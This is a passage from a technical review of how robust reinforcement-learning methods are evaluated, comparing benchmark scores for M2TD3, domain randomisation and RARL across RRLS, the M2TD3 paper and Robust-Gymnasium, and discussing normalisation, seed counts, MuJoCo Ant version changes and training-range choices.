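A more stable scale uses reference scores that don't depend on the methods under test. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, a library of robust methods with its own benchmark, set two reference returns per task and use them for every method, seed and disturbance:

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

For Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, the references are the returns of a random policy and an expert policy on the unmodified robot (−20 and 3,234 for Hopper). With these references, an unlucky result for one method changes only that method's score.

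Converting the RRLS results to this scale also reveals information that the original normalisation hides. The conversion is approximate because the robot models differ slightly between versions.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2TD3, worst case | 9 | 19 | 48 |
| DR, worst case | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| M2TD3, average | 37 | 34 | 94 |
| DR, average | 52 | 52 | 100 |

M2TD3's worst-case score in RRLS is 1 on all three robots. On the fixed scale, its worst case is almost halfway from random to expert on Walker but less than a tenth of the way on Hopper. A later method that beat M2TD3's worst case on Hopper by 204 points would score 2 in RRLS, but it could still fall over early in the episode.

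A policy that does nothing would be another useful reference. A HalfCheetah that applies no torque earns about 0 points whatever its masses and friction. This score normalises to 0.21 on the RRLS worst-case scale, higher than RARL's 0.13. RARL's improvement over TD3 on this robot is therefore no evidence that RARL learned to run under difficult conditions.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rescales an AI model's benchmark results between two references and warns that aggregate scores are comparable only when the references are the same. This applies within RRLS too, because its references, TD3 and M2TD3, have different scores in the worst-case and average-case tables. One unit on Hopper is 204 points in the worst-case table and 460 in the average-case table. DR's mean scores of 0.52 (worst case) and 1.68 (average case) therefore don't imply that its average return is about three times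 as good as its worst-case return.

### How much each robot counts

The RRLS mean gives every robot the same weight. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) points out that equal weights can bias a ranking if several tasks are slight variants of one another. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker aren't quite that similar, but all three move in a vertical plane, and their uncertainty sets all vary the floor friction, the torso mass and a thigh mass. Together they carry 60% of the weight in the mean. DR averages 0.83 on them and RARL 0.25. On the other two robots, where only masses vary, DR averages 0.05 and RARL 0.44. Giving the two groups equal weight would cut DR's lead over RARL from 0.20 to 0.10.

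The median is less sensitive to extreme results, but it can hide failures. AIhub, summarising research on how to evaluate reinforcement learning, notes that a median stays the same even if almost half the tasks score zero. DR's median over the five robots is 0.57, which doesn't show that it was barely better than TD3 on Ant and HumanoidStandup. With only five robots, it's easy to print all five scores.

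### Worst case against average

The next table gives the normalised average scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DR | 1.65 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | 0.69 | −1.30 | −0.99 | 0.47 | −0.35 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | 0.54 | −0.58 | −0.85 | −0.83 | −1.09 | −0.56 |

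M2TD3 leads in the worst-case table and DR leads in this one, but the raw differences support a trade-off between worst-case and average performance for only one of the five robots. The ± figures below are standard errors.

| Robot | Worst case, M2TD3 minus DR | Average, M2TD3 minus DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 2,303 ± 240 | −1,923 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah | −180 ± 317 | −2,169 ± 172 |
| Hopper | 29 ± 67 | −495 ± 108 |
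| HumanoidStandup | 7,014 ± 12,224 | −1,341 ± 8,188 |
| Walker | 896 ± 487 | −300 ± 314 |

The trade-off is large on Ant, where M2TD3's worst-case score is about 2,300 points higher and its average score about 1,900 points lower. With a weighted mix of the two scores, M2TD3 wins only if the worst case gets at least 46% of the weight.

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, DR has a clearly better average than M2TD3, and we can't tell from the data which has the better worst case, so these results favour DR. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah doesn't need cautious training because it stays well balanced even when its masses or friction change. That may partly explain the result, but the changes still matter, since DR's return drops from 6,170 on average to 2,211 in the worst case.

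Walker might also show a trade-off, but neither difference is large enough to be sure. The HumanoidStandup results are too noisy to tell which method is better.

Zouitine and colleagues write that DR has a better worst case than RARL except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Their table shows the reverse, with DR ahead on those three robots and RARL ahead on Ant and HumanoidStandup. The leads on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker are more than three standard errors, but those on Hopper and HumanoidStandup could easily be due to chance. Anyone who cites this comparison should use the table rather than the text.

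They also make a smaller error when discussing averages. They name HumanoidStandup as the only robot on which RARL's average is not worse than TD3's, but RARL also beats TD3 on Ant, by 4,651 to 2,600. They are right that RARL has a better worst case and a lower average than TD3 on the other three robots, and they take this as an example of how robust training can produce policies of little practical use. On HalfCheetah, for example, RARL averages only 207 points, so it barely moves forward even on easy versions of the robot.

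### Would more seeds settle it?

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained how the number of seeds determines the chance of false positives and missed effects. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives worked figures that correspond to a simple rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

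seeds, where *s* is the standard deviation between seeds. A difference as large as the standard deviation needs 16 seeds, and one half as large needs about 64.

If the measured worst-case differences between M2TD3 and DR are accurate, ten seeds are more than enough on Ant. Walker would need about 24 seeds per method, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup about 240 each, and Hopper more than 400. In their time-constrained study, Zouitine and colleagues report that training M2TD3 takes an average of 16 hours on a desktop machine with one graphics card. The 14 extra M2TD3 runs for Walker would take that machine about nine days, which seems worthwhile. The extra runs for Hopper would take over nine months to confirm a difference of 29 points, which is too small to notice in practice.

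*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured how much the uncertainty shrinks with more seeds. Averaged over its tasks, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. M2TD3's worst-case intervals in RRLS, also with ten seeds, range from ±14% on HalfCheetah to ±43% on Walker, so worst-case scores on these uncertainty sets seem to need more seeds than ordinary benchmark scores.

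Making many comparisons also raises the risk of false positives. RRLS has five methods, which form ten pairs, so five robots and two kinds of score give 100 comparisons. If no real differences existed, about five would still look significant at the 5% level. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this, for example with the Bonferroni method, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Even under this strict correction, M2TD3's better worst-case score on Ant would remain significant, as would DR's better average scores on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

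### Bootstrap intervals and interquartile means

A bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by reusing the runs that already exist. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) describes the stratified version, which resamples the runs of each task separately so that every task keeps its weight. For RRLS, the procedure would be:

1. For each method and robot, draw ten scores at random from its ten runs, allowing repeats.
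2. Recalculate the means, including those of TD3 and M2TD3, and normalise with the new values.
3. Average over the five robots.
4. Repeat thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 matters most here because if the reference scores stayed fixed, the interval would leave out their uncertainty. With resampled references, the HumanoidStandup gap would sometimes come close to zero and the overall averages would get very wide intervals, which would accurately reflect how few conclusions this normalisation can support.

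Researchers disagree about how many runs a bootstrap needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that 5 to 10 runs per task were enough for aggregate scores on a set of Atari games, but that a single task needed at least 20 to 30. *Position* (2024) found bootstrap intervals unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds per method and task. RRLS has ten runs and only five tasks, so bootstrap intervals for its scores would probably be too narrow. For the mean on a single robot, they would be about 18% narrower than t-distribution intervals.

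The 2021 Atari study also popularised the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. *FERPO* (2026), for example, still uses it. That paper pools the runs of all tasks in a suite before trimming them, and weights them so that a task with 20 seeds counts no more than one with 10.

In RRLS, pooling M2TD3's 50 normalised scores and trimming them this way would remove about nine of its ten HumanoidStandup runs, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. The aggregate would be much less noisy, but it would hardly include HumanoidStandup. The published tables give only means and standard deviations, which aren't enough to calculate the exact figure.

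The interquartile mean is also poorly suited to a robustness test because, on a single robot, it would ignore the two lowest of ten runs. A method that produces two useless policies in every ten could then score as well as one that never fails. For worst-case scores, it would be better to report all ten values, or at least the lowest alongside the mean.

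## Comparing results from different papers and suites

Comparing the M2TD3 paper with RRLS shows whether a second group got the same robustness scores as the first. Both groups tested M2TD3, DR and a method called RARL on the same three-constant ranges, with ten training runs of 5 million steps for each method and robot.

Tanabe and colleagues give standard errors and Zouitine and colleagues give standard deviations. The last column uses standard errors for both.

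| Method | Robot | Worst case, M2TD3 paper (± standard error) | Worst case, RRLS (± standard deviation) | Change (± standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M2TD3 | Ant | 100 ± 100 | 2,323 ± 649 | +2,223 ± 228 |
| M2TD3 | HalfCheetah | 930 ± 210 | 2,032 ± 410 | +1,102 ± 247 |
| M2TD3 | Hopper | 284 ± 25 | 274 ± 132 | −10 ± 49 |
| M2TD3 | HumanoidStandup | 62,000 ± 6,400 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | +9,900 ± 10,000 |
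| M2TD3 | Walker | 1,940 ± 400 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | +274 ± 581 |
| DR | Ant | −320 ± 30 | 20 ± 395 | +340 ± 128 |
| DR | HalfCheetah | 1,090 ± 60 | 2,211 ± 916 | +1,121 ± 296 |
| DR | Hopper | 210 ± 35 | 245 ± 167 | +35 ± 63 |
| DR | HumanoidStandup | 54,100 ± 3,400 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | +10,800 ± 10,100 |
| DR | Walker | 1,320 ± 340 | 1,318 ± 778 | −2 ± 420 |
| RARL | Ant | −2,380 ± 70 | 960 ± 744 | +3,340 ± 245 |
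| RARL | HalfCheetah | −810 ± 70 | −212 ± 219 | +598 ± 98 |
| RARL | Hopper | 164 ± 46 | 170 ± 46 | +6 ± 48 |
| RARL | HumanoidStandup | 55,400 ± 7,600 | 67,822 ± 21,555 | +12,400 ± 10,200 |
| RARL | Walker | 0 ± 20 | 360 ± 186 | +360 ± 62 |

On Hopper, HumanoidStandup and Walker, the differences between the two sources' scores for M2TD3 and for DR are small enough to be due to chance. On HalfCheetah, both methods score about 1,100 points higher in RRLS. On Ant, M2TD3's score rises from 100 to 2,323, a change of almost ten standard errors.

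Gaps of this size make it risky to copy a baseline score from an older paper. If a new method scored 1,500 on Ant in RRLS, its score would look 15 times as high as M2TD3's 2022 figure, but M2TD3 scores above 1,500 in RRLS.

Differences between two methods agree across papers better than raw scores do. M2TD3 beats DR on the same four robots in both the M2TD3 paper and RRLS, and on HalfCheetah it trails by 160 points in one and 180 in the other. Where the differences agree, a reader can pool them. On Walker, M2TD3 leads by 620 ± 525 in the M2TD3 paper and 896 ± 487 in RRLS, for a weighted average of about 770 ± 360. The pooled lead is a little over two standard errors, while the lead in each paper alone is less than two. Pooling makes no sense for Ant, because the lead is 420 points in one paper and 2,303 in the other.

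### Average scores help to locate the cause

A single robot in the grid can change a worst-case score, but the average scores show whether the whole test became easier. Each cell gives the average from the M2TD3 paper, followed by the average from RRLS.

| Robot | TD3 | DR | M2TD3 | RARL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 316 → 2,600 | 3,620 → 7,501 | 2,660 → 5,577 | −1,310 → 4,651 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,470 → 2,351 | 5,540 → 6,170 | 3,790 → 4,001 | −210 → 207 |
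| Hopper | 1,150 → 733 | 1,500 → 1,688 | 850 → 1,193 | 470 → 276 |
| HumanoidStandup | 101,000 → 100,533 | 104,000 → 110,940 | 109,000 → 109,598 | 87,000 → 104,765 |
| Walker | 2,600 → 2,965 | 4,480 → 4,611 | 4,270 → 4,311 | 210 → 2,493 |

On Ant, every method averages at least 2,280 points more in RRLS. That includes plain TD3, which never trains on the uncertainty set and gains little or nothing on the other robots. So the Ant task probably changed between the two experiments.

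On Walker and HumanoidStandup, the averages of TD3, DR and M2TD3 agree to within 14%. On Hopper, the worst-case scores match, but M2TD3's average is 40% higher in RRLS and TD3's is 36% lower. The matching worst-case scores are weak evidence that the results are comparable, because a Hopper that falls early will score a few hundred points in almost any version of the test.

RARL's average on Walker is 210 in one paper and 2,493 in the other, while the other methods' averages barely differ. This is probably because the two papers use "RARL" for different algorithms.

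### Documented differences

| Setting | M2TD3 paper | RRLS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator | MuJoCo 1.50 with a modified Gym | Gymnasium with a newer MuJoCo |
| Episodes per test robot | 30 | 5 |
| M2TD3 code | original | same official code |
| TD3 code | own version, 100 stored steps per update | CleanRL library, 256 stored steps per update |
| Random actions at the start of TD3 training | 100,000 steps | 25,000 steps |
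| RARL built on | DDPG | TD3 |
| Scale of the constants in training | not stated | 0 to 1 |

The number of test episodes can't explain the higher scores, because using five episodes instead of 30 biases the minimum further downward.

M2TD3's settings barely differ either. The hyperparameters that Zouitine and colleagues list for it match those in Tanabe and colleagues' 2022 paper if their noise rates refer to half of each interval, except for the exploration noise on the actions. Tanabe and colleagues' description of this noise works out at ten times the RRLS value. This is probably a misprint, because they also write that their settings follow TD3, which normally uses the RRLS value.

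Rescaling the constants is an unlikely cause on Ant, because all three ranges are about 2.9 wide and rescaling shrinks them equally.

That leaves the simulator and the robots. According to the Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* page, results from versions 2 and 3 of the tasks are comparable with version 4 for every robot except Ant and the humanoids. Versions 2 and 3 use the old simulator interface, as the M2TD3 code most likely does. RRLS's Ant observation has 27 numbers, which is the version 4 default. The large gap is therefore on Ant, where the developers already advise against comparing results across these versions. For HumanoidStandup, the version difference seems to have had little effect, at least on the averages of TD3 and M2TD3.

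### One Ant, several versions

The Ant task has changed across versions, mainly in how it handles contact forces (the forces on each body part when the robot touches something).

| Version | Simulator | Contact forces in the observation | Contact penalty in the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 3 | MuJoCo below 2.0 | 84 numbers | yes |
| 2 and 3 | MuJoCo 2.0 | 84 zeros | always zero |
| 4 | newer Python interface | none by default | none by default |
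| 5 | newer Python interface | 78 numbers | yes |

The second row lists a bug that users described in the GitHub discussion thread *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, where one pointed out that it made the reward depend on the installed simulator. Two papers that both report results on "Ant-v2" could therefore have used different observations and rewards.

The reward changes are too small to explain the gap between the M2TD3 paper and RRLS. With the default settings in the Farama Foundation's Ant documentation, each of the 84 contact-force values counts for at most 1 after clipping and squaring, and the penalty's weight is 0.0005. The penalty is therefore at most 0.042 per step, or 42 points over a 1,000-step episode. Before version 5, the robot also received its survival bonus on steps where it was unhealthy. By default, the episode ends when the Ant becomes unhealthy, so this adds at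 most one point.

The rule for ending an episode isn't a likely cause either, because the version history lists no change to Ant's height limits.

The difference in observations could matter more, because extra inputs can slow learning. If the modified Gym kept the standard Ant, the 2022 policies received 111 numbers, of which 84 were contact forces, and the RRLS policies received only the other 27. Training M2TD3 on version 4 with and without `use_contact_forces` would test this fairly directly, since the penalty that the option also adds is so small.

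Later users of RRLS face a similar problem because SuReLI's installation instructions tell them to download the latest Gymnasium without fixing a version, so two groups who install it a year apart may run different code. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* introduced version 5 of the MuJoCo tasks together with Gymnasium 1.0. Version 5 changed the friction of Walker's right foot, among other things, but HalfCheetah behaves identically in versions 4 and 5. Even with the same task version, results can't be reproduced exactly unless the MuJoCo version also matches, because rounding differs slightly between releases.

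### The two suites may change different parts of the leg

Another possible explanation for the Ant gap, which neither group mentions, is that the different nominal masses of the two front legs (0.04 and 0.06) belong to different leg segments. The Farama Foundation gives 145.91 grams for a whole leg, which has three segments. Two segments of about 40 grams and one of about 60 would roughly add up to that. So the 2022 "front right leg" is probably the heavier segment, presumably the long lower leg, and the "front left leg" is probably one of the lighter upper ones.

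In RRLS, the lower segment probably has its own parameter, the "ankle". If so, the RRLS version of Ant 3 changes an upper segment on both sides. A 3 kg lower segment is much harder to swing than a 3 kg upper segment because its weight is further from the hip.

The scores fit this account. In the M2TD3 paper, adding the right leg to the set cut DR's average from 6,320 on Ant 2 to 3,620 on Ant 3, and TD3's from 2,280 to 316. In RRLS, their averages on Ant 3 are 7,501 and 2,600, closer to the M2TD3 paper's results for Ant 2. Changed contact forces in the observation wouldn't explain the drop from Ant 2 to Ant 3, since they affect both. But two heavy legs may be much harder than one, so this evidence is only suggestive. Printing the mass of every body part before and after setting the parameter, in both code bases, would settle the question.

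### The HalfCheetah gap

The version history doesn't predict a gap on HalfCheetah, and the averages of TD3 and M2TD3 on this robot are close in the two papers. The improvement is mostly in the worst robots and is almost the same for M2TD3 and DR.

One possible explanation is the grid of test values. If the RRLS lists stop one step short of each upper limit, as the IWOCS results suggest, the highest friction tested on HalfCheetah is 3.61 instead of 4.0. Friction 4.0 was sometimes the worst value when Tanabe and colleagues trained M2TD3 on HalfCheetah 1, so leaving it out could raise the worst-case score of a fairly robust policy. TD3 fails on so many of the robots that leaving out a few hard ones would hardly raise its worst-case score, which did stay about the same (−610 and −546).

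Running one set of finished policies on both grids would test this without new training. Until someone does so, the cause of the HalfCheetah gap remains unknown.

### What "RARL" means

The name RARL covers at least four combinations of adversary and training algorithm.

| Source of the result | What the adversary controls | Built on | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pinto and colleagues, 2017 | forces on the robot | TRPO | their own tasks |
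| M2TD3 paper, main results | masses and friction | DDPG | grid of masses and friction |
| M2TD3 paper, appendix | masses and friction | TRPO | grid of masses and friction |
| M2TD3 paper, force tests | forces on the robot | TD3 or TRPO | newly trained force adversary |
| RRLS | not clearly stated | TD3 | grid of masses and friction |

TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) is an older training method that learns only from data collected with its current policy, so it often needs more data than DDPG or TD3.

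The RRLS paper is unclear about what the adversary controlled during training. Zouitine and colleagues describe RARL as applying forces, but they also write that the experiments use the three-constant sets, and their suite supports both. Either way, the published worst-case scores come from fixed masses and friction. If the adversary applied forces, those scores measure how well robustness to forces carries over to different masses and friction.

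The base algorithm alone can change the result greatly. When an adversary chooses the constants, RARL's worst-case score on Ant 3 is −2,380 with DDPG and −32 with TRPO. In the force tests on Walker, RARL scored 3,110 with TD3 and 140 with TRPO, while plain TD3 scored 3,740. A reader who saw only the TRPO result would blame adversarial training for a failure that is mostly due to TRPO.

The two papers' results differ on whether RARL is better than no robust training. In the main results of Tanabe and colleagues, RARL's worst-case performance on the three-constant sets is lower than plain TD3's on four of the five robots. In RRLS, it is higher on all five. Both results can be correct because they describe different methods.

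Other methods keep their names but change in smaller ways. In the force tests, M2TD3 trains a single adversary instead of its usual five candidates. The appendix doesn't define DR for these tests, but it presumably means random forces, since the tasks have no constants to randomize.

### Robust-Gymnasium's evaluation modes

Comparison gets harder still with Robust-Gymnasium (Gu et al., ICLR 2025), which has two main modes of testing. The disturbance is present during both training and testing in the in-training mode, but only during testing in the post-training mode.

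An RRLS table mixes post-training and in-training tests. TD3 trains on the unmodified robot and is then tested on changed ones, as in a post-training test, while DR and M2TD3 train on the changed robots. The gap between DR and TD3 therefore mainly shows how much it helps to train on the changed robots.

Gu and colleagues can study the same thing by running one algorithm in both modes. When they added random noise to the observations or actions of PPO on HalfCheetah, its return fell quickly as the noise increased, especially in the post-training mode. This is broadly consistent with the RRLS finding that DR beats TD3, although sensor noise and a change of mass are very different problems.

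Even within this one paper, the labels don't always match their definitions. The "post-training" experiment with reward noise trains with the noise and tests without it, which is the reverse of the definition. The definition wouldn't make much sense for rewards anyway, since a trained policy doesn't use them to choose actions.

The usual score in Robust-Gymnasium is the performance "in the original (deployment) environment", though Gu and colleagues mention worst-case and average scores as alternatives. The phrase is ambiguous because the original environment can be quite different from the one where a robot is deployed, and the problem of robustness comes from that difference. If the score means the return on the unmodified robot, it can't be compared with the results in the RRLS tables, which contain no score for the unmodified robot.

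### What the Robust-Gymnasium experiments found

Current methods lose performance under most of the disturbances tested. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse on Ant and Hopper when gravity, wind or body lengths varied. MAPPO and IPPO, two methods for teams of agents, did worse with noise on their observations, actions or rewards. MAPPO's performance dropped less when only some of the agents were affected.

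RSC was more stable than ATLA and DBC on two robot-arm tasks, though it may need to learn more efficiently. PCRPO, a method with safety limits, was more robust to noise than CRPO, and in one test it performed better with noise than without. Gu and colleagues suggest that some disturbance in training may improve performance.

These two successes need an independent check because the RSC and PCRPO papers each share authors with the suite. RSC was also designed to handle misleading correlations, and features of the scene vary together in the two arm tasks, whereas ATLA was designed for attacks on observations. The test is useful for showing what RSC can do, but it isn't a neutral comparison of the three methods.

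The small number of runs is a bigger limitation. The single-agent experiments use three seeds, and the multi-agent experiments use five. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, compared with 0.7 for the ten runs in RRLS.

In one of the frequency tests, for example, PPO's return on Ant was lower with action noise of size 0.01 every 50 steps than with no noise, and it fell further at 0.05 and 0.1. Ant's control signals range from −1 to 1, and noise every 50 steps disturbs 20 steps in a full episode. If the noise is in the same units as the control signals, the smallest setting seems unlikely to do much damage. Some of the difference may well come from random variation between training runs.

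Robust-Gymnasium lists a replay buffer (the store of past experience) of 4,096 steps for SAC, about four full episodes. In RRLS, TD3's buffer holds a million steps. If 4,096 isn't a misprint, a poor result for SAC in Robust-Gymnasium may partly reflect the small buffer.

Even the Ant results within the paper don't all use the same task. The PPO experiments run on version 4 and the OMPO experiments on version 5, which has a longer observation and the contact penalty.

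### Ranks don't transfer between the suites

Robust-Gymnasium compares ten methods, none of which is among the five in RRLS, so readers cannot tell whether the best method in one suite would beat the best in the other.

Adding a shared method would help, but the methods' ranking could still change with the type of disturbance. NR-MDP, which came last in RRLS's static tests, could plausibly do well against Robust-Gymnasium's action noise because it trains for disturbed actions. M2TD3 in its usual form can't be used in some of the tests because it needs a list of physical constants to search, which sensor noise doesn't provide. Gu and colleagues warn that the choice of disturbance settings can strongly affect how algorithms perform.

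The simplest way to link the suites would be to train PPO and SAC on the unmodified robots and test them on the RRLS grids. This needs no new robust method. Another way would be to run DR and M2TD3 on Robust-Gymnasium's range of gravity and report a worst-case score. If they ranked in the same order as on RRLS, that would be some evidence that the ranking reflects the methods and not just RRLS's uncertainty sets.

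### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies differ in nearly every part of the test. The table sets three of them beside RRLS.

| Study | Main test varies | Timing | Score | Runs per method | Methods compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRLS (2024) | three masses, or friction and two masses | fixed for each episode | lowest and mean return over a grid | 10 | TD3, DR, M2TD3, RARL, NR-MDP |
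| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | observations, actions, rewards, gravity, wind, body lengths | every step or at intervals, sometimes unclear | return in the original or deployment environment | 3, or 5 for teams | PPO, SAC, OMPO, RSC, ATLA, DBC and four others |
| UACER (2025) | forces | every step | return against a newly trained adversary | 5 | RARL, QARL, UACER |
| Hamed and colleagues (2026) | mass, damping, motor strength, friction, link length | fixed for each test robot | spread of returns over two groups of 15 robots | best run shown | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC2 |

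Training budgets differ too. RRLS uses 5 million steps, while Robust-Gymnasium's settings work out to 3 million for PPO and SAC but list only 300,000 for OMPO.

PPO and SAC appear in two of the rows, but on different robots and with different scores. RARL also appears in two, and its meaning varies more than that of any other name.

Other recent work adds to the variety. Kim and Shibuya present heat maps, *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* and *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* plot curves over a single constant, and RobustRLlib provides a separate benchmark.

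As far as these studies show, the field has not converged on a common test. They are a small sample, and other groups may well be using the M2TD3 boxes. But the clearest cases of reuse (RRLS, the time-constrained study and IWOCS) all come from overlapping teams. The time-constrained study and RRLS also share the same static scores, so those two count as one experiment.

Papers differ less in procedure than in parameter ranges. The UACER and RACER tests both use a newly trained adversary, as did the force tests of Tanabe and colleagues. Hopper with a changed mass has also become a common test, but Kim and Shibuya make the body both lighter and heavier, while the M2TD3 boxes include only lighter torsos, so a score on one is weak evidence of performance on the other.

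## Choosing ranges for training and for testing

A robustness score depends on both the uncertainty set and how much of that set a method could use in training. In the RRLS comparison, TD3 trains only on the unmodified robot, while Tanabe and colleagues assume that M2TD3 can switch to any robot in the set after every episode.

### What a method may see in training

| Robots available in training | Example methods | What the researcher must supply | When it makes sense |
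| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nominal robot only | TD3, NR-MDP | one simulator | nobody knows what will change, or the policy already exists |
| A few chosen variants | R-MPO | a simulator for each variant | each variant takes work to build, or an engineer knows the likely ones |
| The whole set | DR, M2TD3 | a simulator with adjustable constants, and a range for each | known constants vary within known limits |

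A ranking that mixes these rows reflects access to the uncertainty set as well as the quality of the algorithm. On HalfCheetah in RRLS, TD3 has a worst-case score of −546, while DR, which is TD3 trained with random constants, scores 2,211. M2TD3 adds a search for the worst case and scores 2,032. A paper that compared only M2TD3 with TD3 could credit the max-min objective with a gain of about 2,600 points, when access to the set explains all of it. On Ant, the max-min objective explains most of the gain, because DR scores only about 140 points more than TD3, and M2TD3 scores another 2,300 above DR. DR is therefore an essential control for any method that trains on the set.

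Each kind of access can be justified. Training on the nominal robot alone tests whether a policy can cope with changes that nobody listed in advance, which a score on the training ranges can't show. But if an engineer already knows that the torso may be 20% heavier, there is no reason to withhold this from the training algorithm. Full access suits MuJoCo, where changing a constant takes a line of code. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that methods like R-MPO have an advantage when building a simulator valid over the whole uncertainty set is tedious.

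### Three variants for training and three for testing

R-MPO comes from Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*. It modifies MPO, a standard training method with a critic. The policy acts only on the nominal robot. After each action, though, three altered simulators also compute the next state, and the critic trains towards the worst of the three:

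$$r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2,3}\,Q\big(s'_i,\pi(s'_i)\big)$$

A "soft-robust" version uses the average of the three instead of the minimum. Both versions need simulators that can continue from the same state. With the minimum, the worst variant can change at every step, but a pole's length stays fixed in the tests.

Mankowitz and colleagues hand-picked three training values and three test values for each of nine tasks. They call this common practice and argue that practitioners often know their domain well enough to do this. Five of the tasks show how different the choices are.

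| Task | Constant | Training values | Test values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole swing-up | pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum swing-up | ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Cheetah run | torso length (m) | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Hopper hop | calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 |
| Walker run | thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.40 |

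None of the test values are used in training, but some are much further from the training values than others. In the cartpole task, two of the three test lengths lie between training lengths. In the Walker task, the shortest test thigh is 0.10 m longer than the longest training thigh, and the training range is only 0.025 m wide.

The robust version earned more reward than the non-robust one on the test variants in all nine tasks, with five runs of 30,000 episodes each. The soft-robust version beat the non-robust one in every task except Cheetah, but it didn't beat the robust version. Mankowitz and colleagues show these results only as bar charts, so it's hard to compare the size of the gains with those in other papers.

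The robust agent sees three extra next states for every action, so its advantage could come from having more data. To test this, Mankowitz and colleagues gave the non-robust agent three times as many episodes on two tasks, cartpole balancing and pendulum swing-up. Its scores didn't improve and sometimes got worse, which they attributed to overfitting. This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but not the robust agent's access to data from other versions of the robot, because all the extra episodes came from the nominal one.

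Their comparison with domain randomisation (DR) is more informative, because the DR agent trained on the same three variants. Both the robust and the soft-robust agents clearly beat it on the two tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, but that can't fully explain the result, because the soft-robust agent, like the DR agent, averages over the variants. Some of the gain probably comes from comparing the variants' next states after the same action.

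Good results on held-out variants also depend partly on how well the researcher guesses the test values. Mankowitz and colleagues always used the smallest change in the training set as the nominal value, to highlight how well robust policies handle increasingly large changes. When they moved the nominal pole length closer to the test lengths in cartpole balancing, the three agents performed about equally. In pendulum swing-up, the robust agent kept a clear lead with the middle value as nominal. They also tried moving one of the three training values. Pendulum scores rose as it approached the test values, and cartpole scores fell when it went far past them, to 3.5 m for tests at 2.0 to 2.3 m.

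The paper is also unclear about which pole lengths were unseen during training. For cartpole balancing, the table of settings lists test lengths of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 m, but the main text gives 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 m, and 2.1 m is one of the training lengths.

### A policy that takes the range as an input

A policy trained for one uncertainty set may be too cautious for a narrower one. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) train a single policy that takes the set as an input. An engineer could give it a narrow set for a well-measured robot and a wide set for an unfamiliar one.

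SIRSA narrows the uncertainty set during the episode. Four networks estimate the robot's physical constants from recent experience. The mean of their estimates becomes the centre of the new set, and the spread becomes its width. A critic estimates the returns of 50 robots sampled from this set, and the policy trains to maximise the average of the lowest ones. SIRSA needs extensive access to the true constants during training, using those of 800 robots on HalfCheetah.

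Xie and colleagues tested on 20 new sets, drawing 50 robots from each set and recording the lowest return. The table gives the mean over ten seeds with its standard error. HalfCheetah varies in torso mass, joint friction and joint failures. In the peg task, a robot arm must fit a peg of uncertain size into one of two boxes.

| Method | Receives the set | Narrows the set | HalfCheetah | Peg insertion |
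| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPOpt | no | no | 2,272 ± 218 | 43.2 ± 5.4 |
| Set-EPOpt | yes | no | 3,806 ± 224 | 70.6 ± 3.6 |
| System identification | yes | yes | 3,774 ± 318 | 73.7 ± 4.3 |
| SIRSA | yes | yes | 4,146 ± 112 | 83.4 ± 4.5 |
| Policy with the true constants | not needed | not needed | 4,246 ± 59 | 78.2 ± 3.6 |

Set-EPOpt, which is EPOpt given the set, scored about 1,500 points higher than EPOpt on HalfCheetah, a difference of nearly five standard errors. Access to the set cannot explain the whole difference, because Set-EPOpt also beat EPOpt, by 3,360 to 1,516, when the set was the entire training range and so gave the policy no new information. For WCPG, another risk-sensitive method, receiving the set raised the HalfCheetah score only from 3,747 to 3,871, which is well within the noise.

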